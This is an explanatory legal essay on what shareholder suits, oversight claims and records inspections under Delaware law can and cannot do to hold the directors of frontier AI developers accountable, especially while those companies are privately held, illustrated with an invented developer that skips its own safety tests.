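# What shareholder litigation cannot reach when frontier AI developers are privately held

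## What is shareholder litigation, and which AI developers are still privately held?

Shareholder litigation consists of lawsuits that shareholders bring over how a company's directors and executives have run it, or over what the company told them when they bought their shares. In the United States, these suits are one of the main checks on management, alongside regulators and shareholder votes. They are based on state corporate law, which governs what directors owe the company, and federal securities law, which governs what a company must tell investors and which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces. Delaware's corporate law matters most because so many large American companies have incorporated there.

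Directors of a Delaware corporation owe two fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care roughly requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves. A shareholder who thinks directors have broken these duties can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. A shareholder whose own rights were harmed can bring a direct suit and keep any money recovered.

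Which of these suits are practical depends partly on whether the company is listed. A listed company has shares that trade on a stock exchange and must file public reports, while a privately held company has no exchange-traded shares and files no public reports with the SEC. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, currently include both kinds.

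### A developer breaks its own safety policy

Acme is an invented developer, a Delaware corporation with one billion shares that trade in New York. It has published a policy that it will not release a new model until testers have finished checking whether the model can help someone break into computer systems. A rival is about to launch, so Acme's chief executive releases the new model with the checks half done. The directors receive no regular reports on safety testing and never ask for any. Acme's next annual report repeats that the company follows its policy.

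Two months later, criminals use the model to break into a hospital chain and steal patient records. A newspaper learns about the skipped tests. Acme's largest customer, a bank, cancels a $400 million contract, and the shares fall from $100 to $85. A pension fund held 10,000 Acme shares before the release and bought another 10,000 after the annual report came out. What can the fund do?

The fund would probably start by asking for records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute gives stockholders the right to inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The fund would ask for board minutes and whatever the directors received about safety testing. The inspection would yield no money, but the records might reveal that the board never discussed testing.

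With that in hand, the fund could bring a derivative suit against the directors. Its most natural theory would be an oversight claim, also called a Caremark claim after a 1996 Delaware case, which alleges that the directors, in bad faith, failed to set up or heed a system for monitoring the company's main risks. The claim is hard to win, and because it belongs to Acme, the fund must first convince a court that the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue. If the fund succeeds and the directors' insurers pay $50 million, the money goes to Acme. The fund owns 20,000 of Acme's billion shares, so its portion of the benefit is worth about $1,000. A shareholder that small would not sue for the payout, and in practice the lawyers, who can collect a fee out of the recovery, often have more at stake than the shareholder they represent.

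The fund could also join a securities class action, a suit on behalf of many investors alleging that false or missing disclosure distorted the price they paid. Here the false statement is the line in the annual report. The fund can claim at most $15 a share on the 10,000 shares it bought afterwards, or $150,000, and probably less, since some of the fall in price may have had other causes. It can claim nothing on the 10,000 shares it already held, because the statement did not induce it to buy them. The money comes from Acme and its insurers, so shareholders who kept their shares help to pay those who bought at the distorted price.

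Shareholder litigation does not compensate the hospital's patients. The inspection right gives shareholders information, the derivative suit recovers money for the company, and the class action compensates investors who overpaid. Neither the public nor the people who use the model can bring any of the three or collect from them. Patients would have to rely on ordinary injury claims or regulators, and those routes do not depend on who owns Acme.

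Shareholder suits seem to give outsiders some protection through deterrence, because directors who expect to answer for a skipped test will ask about tests. But this works only when harm to outsiders also causes a loss to Acme. If the bank had stayed and the share price had held, the patients would have been just as badly off, and the fund would have had very little to recover. Shareholders can also want less caution, and many would have been pleased with the early release if it had won Acme $2 billion in new business. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has faced a version of this problem since it went public. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story in The New Indian Express, described shareholder pressure to draw profits from a technology whose makers call it an existential threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario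 Amodei, described the pull between safety and progress the same day as one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company".

### What changes if the same developer is private

If Acme were not listed on a stock exchange but everything else stayed the same, the fund would still have at least two of its three tools, derivative suits and inspection rights, though many people think of these as features of public companies. The inspection right belongs to the stockholders of any Delaware corporation. For a derivative suit, the plaintiff must have owned shares when the wrong took place, whether or not those shares trade anywhere.

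One of the best-known oversight cases of recent years arose at a private company. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker with no exchange-traded shares, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. A stockholder used his inspection right to get board records and then sued derivatively. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let his oversight claim proceed because his complaint supported the inference that the board had made no effort to monitor food safety. Acme's facts look much like these, with a dangerous model in place of listeria.

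The mistake is understandable because the suits that make the news mostly concern listed companies, where plaintiffs' lawyers can find a client among thousands of shareholders and estimate damages from a visible fall in the share price. Sorting the rules into three groups helps show what changes with ownership.

Companies that must report to the public have to file annual and quarterly reports, give prompt notice of certain major events, and follow the federal rules that let shareholders put proposals to a vote. Other companies don't. The usual securities class action depends on these requirements. It alleges that a mandatory report misled investors, and because the market price reflects what the report said, thousands of buyers can sue together without each proving that they read it. Fraud in the sale of shares is illegal at a private company too, and an investor who was lied to in a funding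 round could sue for its own loss. But there would be no public report or market price on which to base a case for all investors.

General corporate rules, including fiduciary duties, derivative suits, oversight claims and the inspection right, apply to every Delaware corporation. Shareholders of private ones seldom use them, because few people are both able and willing to do so. If Acme is private, it might have a few hundred shareholders, mostly founders, employees and venture funds. The large funds usually have a board seat or a contract that gets them information, and a fund that sues one startup may find the next one reluctant to take its money. Some employees hold options, which are not yet shares. Some outsiders own part of a special purpose vehicle, an entity that pools money to hold one company's shares, so Acme's register lists the vehicle instead of them.

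The last group of limits binds shareholders even after a listing. Courts defer to honest business decisions, including bad ones. Boards decide first whether the company sues. Founders can hold shares with extra votes, and a company can write restrictions on lawsuits into its governing documents, as SpaceX has done. If Acme, now private, listed its shares, the pension fund would gain public reports and a workable class action but would still face these limits.

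Confusing the groups can lead someone to treat oversight claims as available only against public companies and wrongly conclude that no shareholder can hold OpenAI's directors to account. It can also lead someone to expect too much from Anthropic's listing, because some limits on shareholder litigation remain after a company goes public.

### Who is private and who is listed in December 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the largest developer still privately held, and it has been moving toward a listing all year. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the public. The company said it had not settled the timing because some of what it wanted to do was "likely easier as a private company" (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

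A confidential filing gives outside shareholders no disclosures to base a lawsuit on. SEC staff review a draft and send comments, and the company need not publish the document until shortly before it starts pitching the shares to investors. When it filed, OpenAI had still not told the public how much money it made. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Associated Press in April that it was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for instance in how it measured revenue. That may well be true, but the practice is voluntary, and no outside shareholder can sue if it lapses. Friar said that with a listing, "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you".

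The date then slipped. By the end of June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company might wait while its chief executive, Sam Altman, held out for a trillion-dollar valuation. In September Altman himself ruled out 2026, for a different reason. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes him calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given what was happening with safety. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI's makers were moving too fast. On 1 December, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the expected listing in the first half of 2027. It also reported that OpenAI had cut a planned private round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25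 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

These accounts can all be true, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. If safety was the main reason, it is odd that the delay also postpones the public reports that would let investors hold OpenAI to what it says about safety.

Private companies can now be very large. OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion in June, which Friar estimates would place it among the 15 largest companies in the S&P 500. By Garfinkle's count, investors have put more than $180 billion into it.

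The other private developers are smaller, and private money has been easy for them to find:

- Safe Superintelligence is the startup of Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported on 27 July that the chipmaker Nvidia had taken a substantial stake in it, though it had no product. A month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave its total funding as $7 billion. A company with no product has no large customer to lose, so a shareholder there would struggle to point to the kind of loss that Acme suffered.
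- Thinking Machines Lab belongs to another OpenAI alumna, its former technology chief Mira Murati. It was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion*. In November a Russian-language report, Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, put the planned round at $5 billion and added that a third of the team had left.
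- Mistral, the French developer, announced a €3 billion round at a valuation above €21 billion in Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung led it, as Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) reported on 8 September.
- DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June, more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), by the account of Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. By October it had raised another $15 billion, nearly twice its initial target, and was considering a listing in Shanghai, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

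Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, also appears to be private still.

Two of the leading American developers became publicly listed only this year. One is xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, which his rocket company SpaceX acquired on 2 February. SpaceX listed in June, so xAI passed from private to listed ownership without an offering of its own. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026) reported a complaint from a shareholder group, SOC Investment Group, that the offering documents left out the departure of xAI's co-founders after the deal. The group said the departures should have prompted a reassessment of xAI's value. Thinking Machines has lost a third of its people, but it is privately held and has no public filing that could be challenged in this way.

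Anthropic began trading on 19 November and ended its first day with a market value of $1.75 trillion. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax had listed in Hong Kong in January, a day apart.

| Developer | Home | Status in early December 2026 | Date to note |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Private | Confidential filing announced 8 June 2026; listing expected in the first half of 2027 |
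| Safe Superintelligence | United States and Israel | Private | Nvidia stake reported 27 July 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | Private | Private round in preparation, November 2026 |
| Mistral | France | Private | Private round reported 8 September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | Private | Second private round reported 23 October 2026; possible Shanghai listing |
| Moonshot AI | China | Apparently private | No known listing date |
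| Microsoft | United States | Listed | 1986 |
| Amazon | United States | Listed | 1997 |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | United States | Listed | 2004, as Google |
| Meta | United States | Listed | 2012, as Facebook |
| SpaceX (xAI) | United States | Listed | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | United States | Listed | 19 November 2026 |
| Zhipu | China | Listed in Hong Kong | 8 January 2026 |
| MiniMax | China | Listed in Hong Kong | 9 January 2026 |

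Shareholders' legal options depend on where a company's shares are traded and which country's company law governs it. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the US Supreme Court limited the main federal securities-fraud provision to shares on American exchanges and other purchases made in the United States, so someone who buys Zhipu shares in Hong Kong cannot join an American class action over them. Hong Kong has no close equivalent to the American class action. French company law governs Mistral and Chinese company law governs DeepSeek, so Delaware's rules on derivative suits and inspecting company records do not apply to either.

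Size also matters among the American companies. AI models are one of many product lines at a company as large as Amazon or Alphabet, so losing a customer the size of Acme's bank might not move the share price at all. Even with a skipped safety test and a full set of public reports, the pension fund would then have no price fall on which to base a class action.

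## Can a shareholder of a private AI developer sue its directors?

A shareholder of a private Delaware corporation can bring a derivative suit against its directors under nearly the same rules as a shareholder of a listed one, and those rules make such suits difficult for both. Delaware law leaves the running of a company to its directors, including the decision whether the company should sue someone. A derivative suit takes that decision away from them, so much of the law concerns when a court will let a shareholder bring one.

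Suppose Acme is private when it releases its half-tested model and loses its $400 million contract with the bank. A former Acme engineer owns 5,000 shares, which she got by exercising stock options before she left. She thinks the directors should have asked about safety testing and wants them to pay Acme for the loss.

### Owning the shares at the right time

Section 327 of Delaware's corporation statute requires a plaintiff to have owned shares when the wrong took place. It sets no minimum holding, according to H2O's *DGCL § 327*, a page of an online law casebook, so a single share would be enough. An employee who holds only unexercised options could not sue.

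Whether a shareholder can sue may depend on when the wrong took place. The board of SmileDirect, which sold teeth aligners, approved a sale of insiders' stock before the company's IPO, and the sale took effect afterwards. *Chancery Court Says Transaction Timing Is Everything for Derivative Suit Standing Decision* (Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog, 2021) reports that the court used the date of approval, so people who first bought shares in the IPO could not sue. By the same reasoning, if OpenAI went public in 2027, someone who bought shares on the first day of trading could not sue over a decision the board made in 2026, even if most of the damage came later.

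The engineer also has to keep her shares until the case ends. If a larger company bought all of Acme for cash, she would normally lose the right to continue the suit, because the claim passes to the buyer. Sirkin, in *Standing at the Singularity of the Effective Time*, cites a 1988 Delaware Supreme Court ruling for this rule. The buyer could still sue Acme's old directors, but it would seldom want to because it has just negotiated a deal with them.

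### Getting past the board

The Delaware Court of Chancery, the trial court that hears most of the state's corporate disputes, requires a derivative plaintiff either to ask the board to sue, which lawyers call making a demand, or to explain in detail why asking would be futile. Courts usually respect a board's refusal, so most plaintiffs skip the demand and argue futility.

Shareholders don't get discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence, to help them argue that asking the board to sue would be futile. In a case against Boeing's directors, the judge limited the plaintiffs to the company records they had obtained through their inspection right, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025).

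The test for futility comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). In 2016 Facebook's board had backed a change to the company's shares that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his stock and keep control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. By then it had spent more than $20 million on its defense, and it paid the shareholders' lawyers more than $68 million. A pension fund then brought a derivative suit to recover that money for the company. The court asked three questions about each director:

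- Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
- Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability for it?
- Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half of the board, the plaintiff can proceed without a demand. The pension fund could not show this, and the court upheld the dismissal of its suit.

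Directors seldom face a substantial likelihood of liability for a bad decision. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis, and they do not second-guess the result. Facebook, like most large Delaware companies, also had an exculpation clause, a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. Such a clause can cover even gross negligence, though not disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law. A director who was only careless is therefore unlikely to be held liable, so the court trusts him to decide whether the company should sue. In the Facebook case, the court accepted that an impartial board might even turn down a claim that was likely to succeed, because of the time and money it would take.

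Say Acme has five directors: the chief executive, a co-founder, partners from two venture capital funds, and a retired professor. The engineer needs to show that three of them could not judge her claim impartially. The chief executive is the easiest because he made the release decision. She might also show that the co-founder depends on him. The venture partners are harder. In the Facebook case, the complaint described the director Peter Thiel as Zuckerberg's close friend and mentor, and alleged that Thiel's fund got good "deal flow" from its association with the company. The court found this insufficient, partly because the complaint did not identify any deals. Venture investors on AI boards have many relationships like this, and an outsider will rarely know which deals came from them.

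So the engineer would do better to argue that most of the directors face liability themselves. With an exculpation clause in place, the engineer would have to allege bad faith, which for a skipped safety test would be done through an oversight claim.

### What an oversight claim requires

The oversight claim dates from the 1996 *Caremark* decision, in which Chancellor William Allen called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" (*Duty of Oversight*, 2026). In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can prove it by showing either that the directors utterly failed to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or that they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Such a knowing failure is bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty,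 so an exculpation clause does not cover it.

For more than two decades, these claims almost always failed early. Then *Marchand v. Barnhill* gave plaintiffs a model to follow. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. Yet Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report on the subject, and no regular time to discuss it. Managers dealt with food inspectors, but the court held that the directors also had to make some effort themselves.

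The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular safety reports, so the court let the suit proceed. Boeing settled and agreed to strengthen its board's oversight of safety.

A later suit over Boeing's safety failures is a warning for anyone planning to sue an AI developer. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off a 737 MAX 9 at 15,000 feet. Federal inspectors then found 97 alleged breaches of manufacturing rules, and shareholders sued again. By then the board had a safety committee and discussed safety at every meeting, so the plaintiffs argued that it had ignored warnings. They filled 95 pages with examples from the board's own reports. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in August 2026.

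The judge, Morgan Zurn, who had also decided the 2021 case, said that this risked turning good reporting into "evidence of disloyalty". According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a report is a red flag only if it reached the directors, it pointed clearly to illegality or impending serious harm to the company, they consciously ignored it, and it was closely connected to the harm that followed. In one example that Zurn rejected, Boeing's board knew that workers were still certifying steps that did not meet requirements, and that efforts to stop this had not yet brought meaningful improvement. The judge treated the problem as a risk that management was working on.

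Plaintiffs have done better in other recent rulings. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and colleagues) contrasts Boeing with a 2025 case about Regions Bank. The court in that case counted a former executive's complaint as a red flag, and inferred bad faith because the board took a year and a half to end illegal practices while it looked for ways to replace the revenue. A claim also survived against the directors and officers of eXp World over their response to reports of sexual misconduct, according to Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026). Boards seem to do worst when they knowingly put off obeying the law, and those that respond to a problem, even badly, generally win.

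### Is model safety "mission critical"?

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). In June, *Operational AI Washing*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Akerman, reported that there was still no final decision, and none appears to have followed by early December. The closest is a May ruling by the head of the Court of Chancery, but it was in a fraud case over false claims about a company's AI (Bloomberg Government, *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case*, 2026).

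Akerman's lawyers cite Blue Bell and Boeing to argue that directors cannot stay passive about a risk central to how a company operates or makes money. That argument looks strong for Acme, which sells only models. Meson (2026), in *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty*, goes further and treats any decision to build or deploy AI as triggering the oversight duty. That seems too broad, because approving a customer-service chatbot is an ordinary business decision, and courts have been reluctant to review those.

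The weak point in the engineer's case is that Blue Bell and Boeing sold products that federal regulators inspected, whereas Acme broke only its own policy. In the 2026 Boeing ruling, the judge separated the risk of breaking the law from business risk, which courts leave to directors. She quoted a 2022 decision about SolarWinds, a software company that had been hacked. That decision held that, where no statute or regulation applies, how hard a company tries to prevent outsiders from committing crimes against it is a business question. The SolarWinds judge added that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, but could imagine an extreme case that would. Acme's directors would argue that criminal misuse of a model is the same kind of problem.

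A legal duty to test would change the argument. California's frontier AI law requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so skipping a test promised in a framework could break the law as well as the promise. If Acme is large enough to be covered, the engineer could argue that the directors had no system for learning whether the company was complying. If no such law applied, she would be asking the court to extend the doctrine.

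Her complaint would also need specific facts showing that the board had no committee responsible for model safety, that no rule required testers or managers to report to the board, and that its minutes did not mention model safety for months or years. She would then have to connect this lack of oversight to the hospital break-in and the lost contract. In this example, she has most of what she needs if she can get the minutes.

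Real developers are unlikely to have no board-level system for overseeing safety. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety and security since 2024, so a shareholder there would probably have to show that directors ignored warnings, as the Boeing plaintiffs tried to do. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes a law requiring every AI startup to have a board-level safety committee. That might well get more information to directors, but it would also remove the easiest oversight claim against them, that they had no such system. This is not a reason to oppose the proposal, since the doctrine exists largely to push boards to set up these systems. But it does make shareholder suits a poor check on a board that hears about a danger, discusses it, and releases the model anyway.

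### Deals with insiders and the 2025 safe harbors

Shareholders of private companies do sue directors, but the known cases are mostly about money. In a recent one, early investors in Footprint International challenged a financing round that diluted their stakes. Their share class lost its special protections and its director, and the board shrank from ten members to four, all affiliated with the funds on the other side of the suit (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The court allowed some of the claims against directors to proceed (Foley & Lardner, *Guilbeau v. Footprint Int’l Holdco, Inc*, 2026).

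Delaware made such suits harder to win in March 2025, when it amended section 144 of its corporation statute. The amendments created safe harbors, which are procedures that protect a transaction from challenge even if a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a personal interest in it. Suppose Acme's chief executive controls the company and also owns a data-center business that rents computers to Acme. Before the amendments, he might have had to prove in court that the rental price was fair. Now the contract is generally safe if disinterested shareholders approve it, or if a properly informed committee of disinterested directors approves it in good faith.

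The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* on 27 February 2026, as Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains. It rejected opponents' arguments that the amendments unconstitutionally took away the Court of Chancery's powers and wiped out claims that shareholders already had. The amendments also apply to deals made before they passed, unless a case was already pending on 17 February 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law*. Footprint's investors had sued in time, so the old rules governed their case.

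Boards still have to follow safe harbor procedures properly. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery refused to apply a safe harbor at an early stage of *Dodiya v. Franklin*, where the complaint described a "striking breakdown in corporate governance" (see Sidley's *Strayed from the Path*).

In one respect, the amendments are harder on shareholders of listed companies than on shareholders of private ones. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, courts must now apply a heightened presumption that the director is disinterested. Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened* reported that the Court of Chancery held in *Ayers v. Foley* (June 2026) that this also applies to demand futility. A plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption. The engineer does not face it while Acme is private, but after a listing would face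 it for any director the board found independent. The safe harbors do not help Acme's directors with the skipped test, because they protect transactions, not failures to monitor.

### Why these suits are rare in private companies

If the law is much the same, the shareholders must be the reason there are so few suits. Fan and Nguyen describe the usual pattern, in which venture investors take board seats and together hold most of the votes. An investor with that power can replace the chief executive, so it has little reason to bring a lawsuit that would name its own partner as a defendant.

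That leaves employees, former employees and small investors. An employee who sues may lose her job. A former employee has less to lose, but she may still need the company's permission to sell her shares, which gives her a reason to stay on good terms. A shareholder who cannot sell has more reason to sue than one who can, but she still has little to gain. If the directors' insurers paid Acme $50 million, the engineer's share of the benefit would be worth $250.

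At listed companies, lawyers who work for a portion of the recovery solve this problem, and a fall in the share price alerts them to possible claims. Acme is private, so they would get no such signal, and its shareholder list is not public either. Lawyers would learn of the skipped tests only because a newspaper reported them. This obstacle is probably smaller for OpenAI than for most private companies, since reporters cover it so closely.

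Some investors have also promised not to sue. In the leading case, *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P. v. Rich*, the judge (Laster, 2023) had to decide whether such a promise was valid. Venture funds had invested almost $39 million in Fugue, a cloud-security startup that by early 2021 was short of money and could not find a buyer. George Rich led a group that invested roughly $8 million on harsh terms. The funds exchanged their preferred stock for common stock, and agreed to support any later sale of the company that met eight criteria and not to sue over it.

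A potential buyer got in touch within months. The two independent directors resigned. The remaining three approved a second issue of cheap preferred stock, some of it to Rich and another director, and large option grants to themselves. Fugue was then sold for $120 million. The funds sued despite their promise. They argued that the sale gave them nothing for their claims over the insiders' deals and ended their standing to pursue those claims.

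Laster upheld the promise not to sue in principle because it was clear, it covered a specific kind of sale, and experienced investors had accepted it as part of a bargain. It also followed a model agreement from the National Venture Capital Association, so investors in other startups have probably signed similar promises. But he ruled that it could not protect anyone from liability for intentional wrongdoing, and he let the suit proceed because the complaint plausibly alleged bad faith. He added that a broad waiver of all fiduciary claims would be "a non-starter", and that even a narrow one would likely be unreasonable if it bound ordinary retail investors.

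Promises like Fugue's are therefore an obstacle to suits over the sale of a company, but they probably do not explain why there are no suits over safety. A shareholder bringing an oversight claim must allege that directors consciously neglected their duties, which is close to the conduct that Laster said a promise could not excuse. Acme's engineer would also have a good argument that she is more like a retail investor than a venture fund, although this was not at issue in the Fugue case.

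### People who only think they own shares

Many people who have invested in private AI developers are not legally shareholders. In a notice first posted in February 2026, nine months before its listing, Anthropic (2026) warned that any transfer of its stock without the board's approval was void, and that the buyer "would not be recognized as a stockholder" and would have no stockholder rights. The company also barred special purpose vehicles from acquiring its stock. The notice drew wide attention in May because it named eight trading platforms, including Forge and Hiive, which both said they handled only approved transfers (Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales*).

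People who hold shares through someone else can sometimes bring a derivative suit. Those who buy listed shares through a broker usually do not appear on the company's register, but they are the beneficial owners, meaning that the shares are held for them, and that is enough under Delaware law. In *Saks v. Gamble*, Seitz (1955) required the plaintiff to show that she was "at least a beneficial owner" when the wrong took place.

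A member of a special purpose vehicle usually cannot sue the developer's directors, because the shares belong to the vehicle. If anyone can sue, it is the vehicle, and its manager decides whether to do so. A manager who hopes to take part in the developer's next funding round has good reason not to sue.

Delaware courts treat these layers of ownership as separate shareholders even when the same person is behind all of them. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Applies Contemporaneous Ownership Requirement* describes a case in which an investor had held shares through one company since 1999 and moved them to another in 2015. The court would not let him sue over conduct before the move. It acknowledged serious criticism of the contemporaneous ownership rule but still applied it. Judges can make an exception to prevent a "complete failure of justice", as Morris James (2022) explains, but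 they have done so only where the harm could not be remedied in other ways.

Buying a tokenized share or signing a forward contract does not by itself make someone a shareholder with a claim against the developer's board. A tokenized share is a digital token meant to track the price of a stock, and a forward contract is an agreement to receive shares at a later date. In either case, the buyer often has only a promise. If the promise is broken, the buyer can sue whoever made it.

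Anthropic's warning may have overstated its legal position in some cases. As Axios pointed out, Delaware limits restrictions that a company adopts after someone has acquired the stock, and these generally need that holder's agreement. Some transfers that a company calls void may therefore be valid. But a buyer who wanted to sue the directors would first have to prove that she owned the shares, probably against the company's opposition. Axios thought Anthropic was unlikely to do much enforcement because the legal trouble could have delayed its IPO. Buyers whom a private developer leaves alone may not find out for years whether they own the shares, and suing its directors would quickly prompt the company to check.

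## Can a shareholder see the company's records?

Any stockholder of a Delaware corporation can demand to see some of its records, but since 2025 that right has covered little beyond documents that reached the board. This limit matters for Acme because the engineer's oversight claim depends on what the directors' minutes leave out, and she cannot get those minutes through discovery.

Suppose a former Acme safety tester exercised his options, left with 100,000 shares (0.01% of the company), and later read in the newspaper that Acme had released a model with half its checks undone. He wants the board's minutes on the release. The size of his stake doesn't matter, because section 220 sets no minimum holding.

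### Making the demand

The tester has to send Acme a written demand under oath. The Delaware Code requires him to act in good faith, to have a proper purpose, and to describe that purpose and the records he wants with "reasonable particularity". If Acme refuses, or does not reply within five business days, he can ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection.

Courts are strict about the formalities of a demand to inspect records. The Delaware Supreme Court (2025) upheld the denial of an inspection at FloSports, a private sports-streaming company, partly because the stockholders had signed their sworn statements two weeks before the demand itself. Thomas Keesling, a former consultant to a private company called World Class Health, needed four attempts. In *Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc*, Mitchell (2026) rejected his first two demands because he had sent them before the company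 issued his shares, and the third because it was not under oath. Mitchell is a magistrate, so the parties can ask a judge to review the report.

Keesling's case is the closest real match to the tester's. He owned 5,000 shares bought by exercising options, he represented himself, and he wanted to investigate a company whose only director was its chief executive.

A proper purpose relates to the person's interest as a stockholder. Valuing one's shares qualifies, and so does investigating possible mismanagement. Wanting to warn the public about a dangerous model would probably not qualify by itself. To investigate mismanagement, a stockholder needs a "credible basis", meaning some evidence from which a court can infer that wrongdoing may have occurred. This is the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law. Keesling met it with discrepancies between a planned acquisition and the company's later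 conduct, questions about two funding rounds, and the company's single-director board.

The tester does not have to show that the wrongdoing he suspects would support a lawsuit. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled this in 2020, in a case about the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen. The rule helps him because Acme broke only its own safety policy, and a court might not hold directors liable for that.

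The newspaper story would probably give him a credible basis. In March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on a demand for records of the media company Paramount. McCarter & English's *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands* explains that, after the ruling, press reports can help establish suspicion even when they rely on confidential sources. *Hindsight Is 20/20* (Rosenello and Brown, 2026) describes another part of the ruling, decided 3–2, under which a court may also consider evidence that emerged after the stockholder sent the demand, in exceptional circumstances. If a second newspaper published Acme's internal messages while the tester's case was pending, he might be able to rely on them without starting again.

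### What a court can order since 2025

Until 2025 the statute did not define "books and records", so judges decided case by case how much a stockholder needed. When the formal records were not enough, they sometimes included emails, as Perkins Coie (2025) explains, citing a 2019 ruling about Palantir, a data-analysis company that was then private. Emails were still the exception, according to Morris James. But some orders came close to full discovery, and *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes the March 2025 amendments as the legislature's response to those orders.

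The amendments replaced the judges' case-by-case approach with a closed list of nine kinds of record:

- the certificate of incorporation
- the bylaws
- minutes of stockholder meetings and written stockholder consents from the past three years
- communications to stockholders generally from the past three years
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of their actions
- materials given to the board or a committee in connection with its actions
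- annual financial statements for the past three years
- agreements that give particular stockholders certain control rights
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers

There are two exceptions. If a company has no minutes or no annual financial statements, the court can order their "functional equivalent". In *Robert F. Moran v. UNATION, Inc*, another magistrate's report, Wright (2025) interpreted this as documents that convey substantially the same information. Moran had been chief executive of Unation, a private company that runs an events platform, and its chairman had kept financial and board records from him. Unation did not defend the case. Wright inferred from the withholding that Unation probably didn't have some of these records, and ordered the company to produce nearly everything Moran asked for.

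A court can order other specific records, but only if the stockholder shows a "compelling need" and proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that they are necessary and essential to the stockholder's purpose. Stockholders have had some success when seeking records to value their shares. Mitchell (2026), in *Albert Richards v. CNI Holdings, Inc*, granted extra valuation records to a minority investor in a private company after his expert testified that the information he had was not enough for a reliable estimate. It is harder to see what evidence would persuade a court that a stockholder needs internal emails to investigate wrongdoing. Mitchell refused Keesling's request for emails and text messages.

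Internal safety evaluations are not on the statute's list of records. A slide deck that summarized test results and recommended a release would count if the directors used it to make a decision. The testers' full results would not count, and neither would records of staff arguing about whether the model was ready. If the board received a safety report but took no action on it, Acme could argue that the report is not covered either, since the statute covers materials provided "in connection with actions taken by the board".

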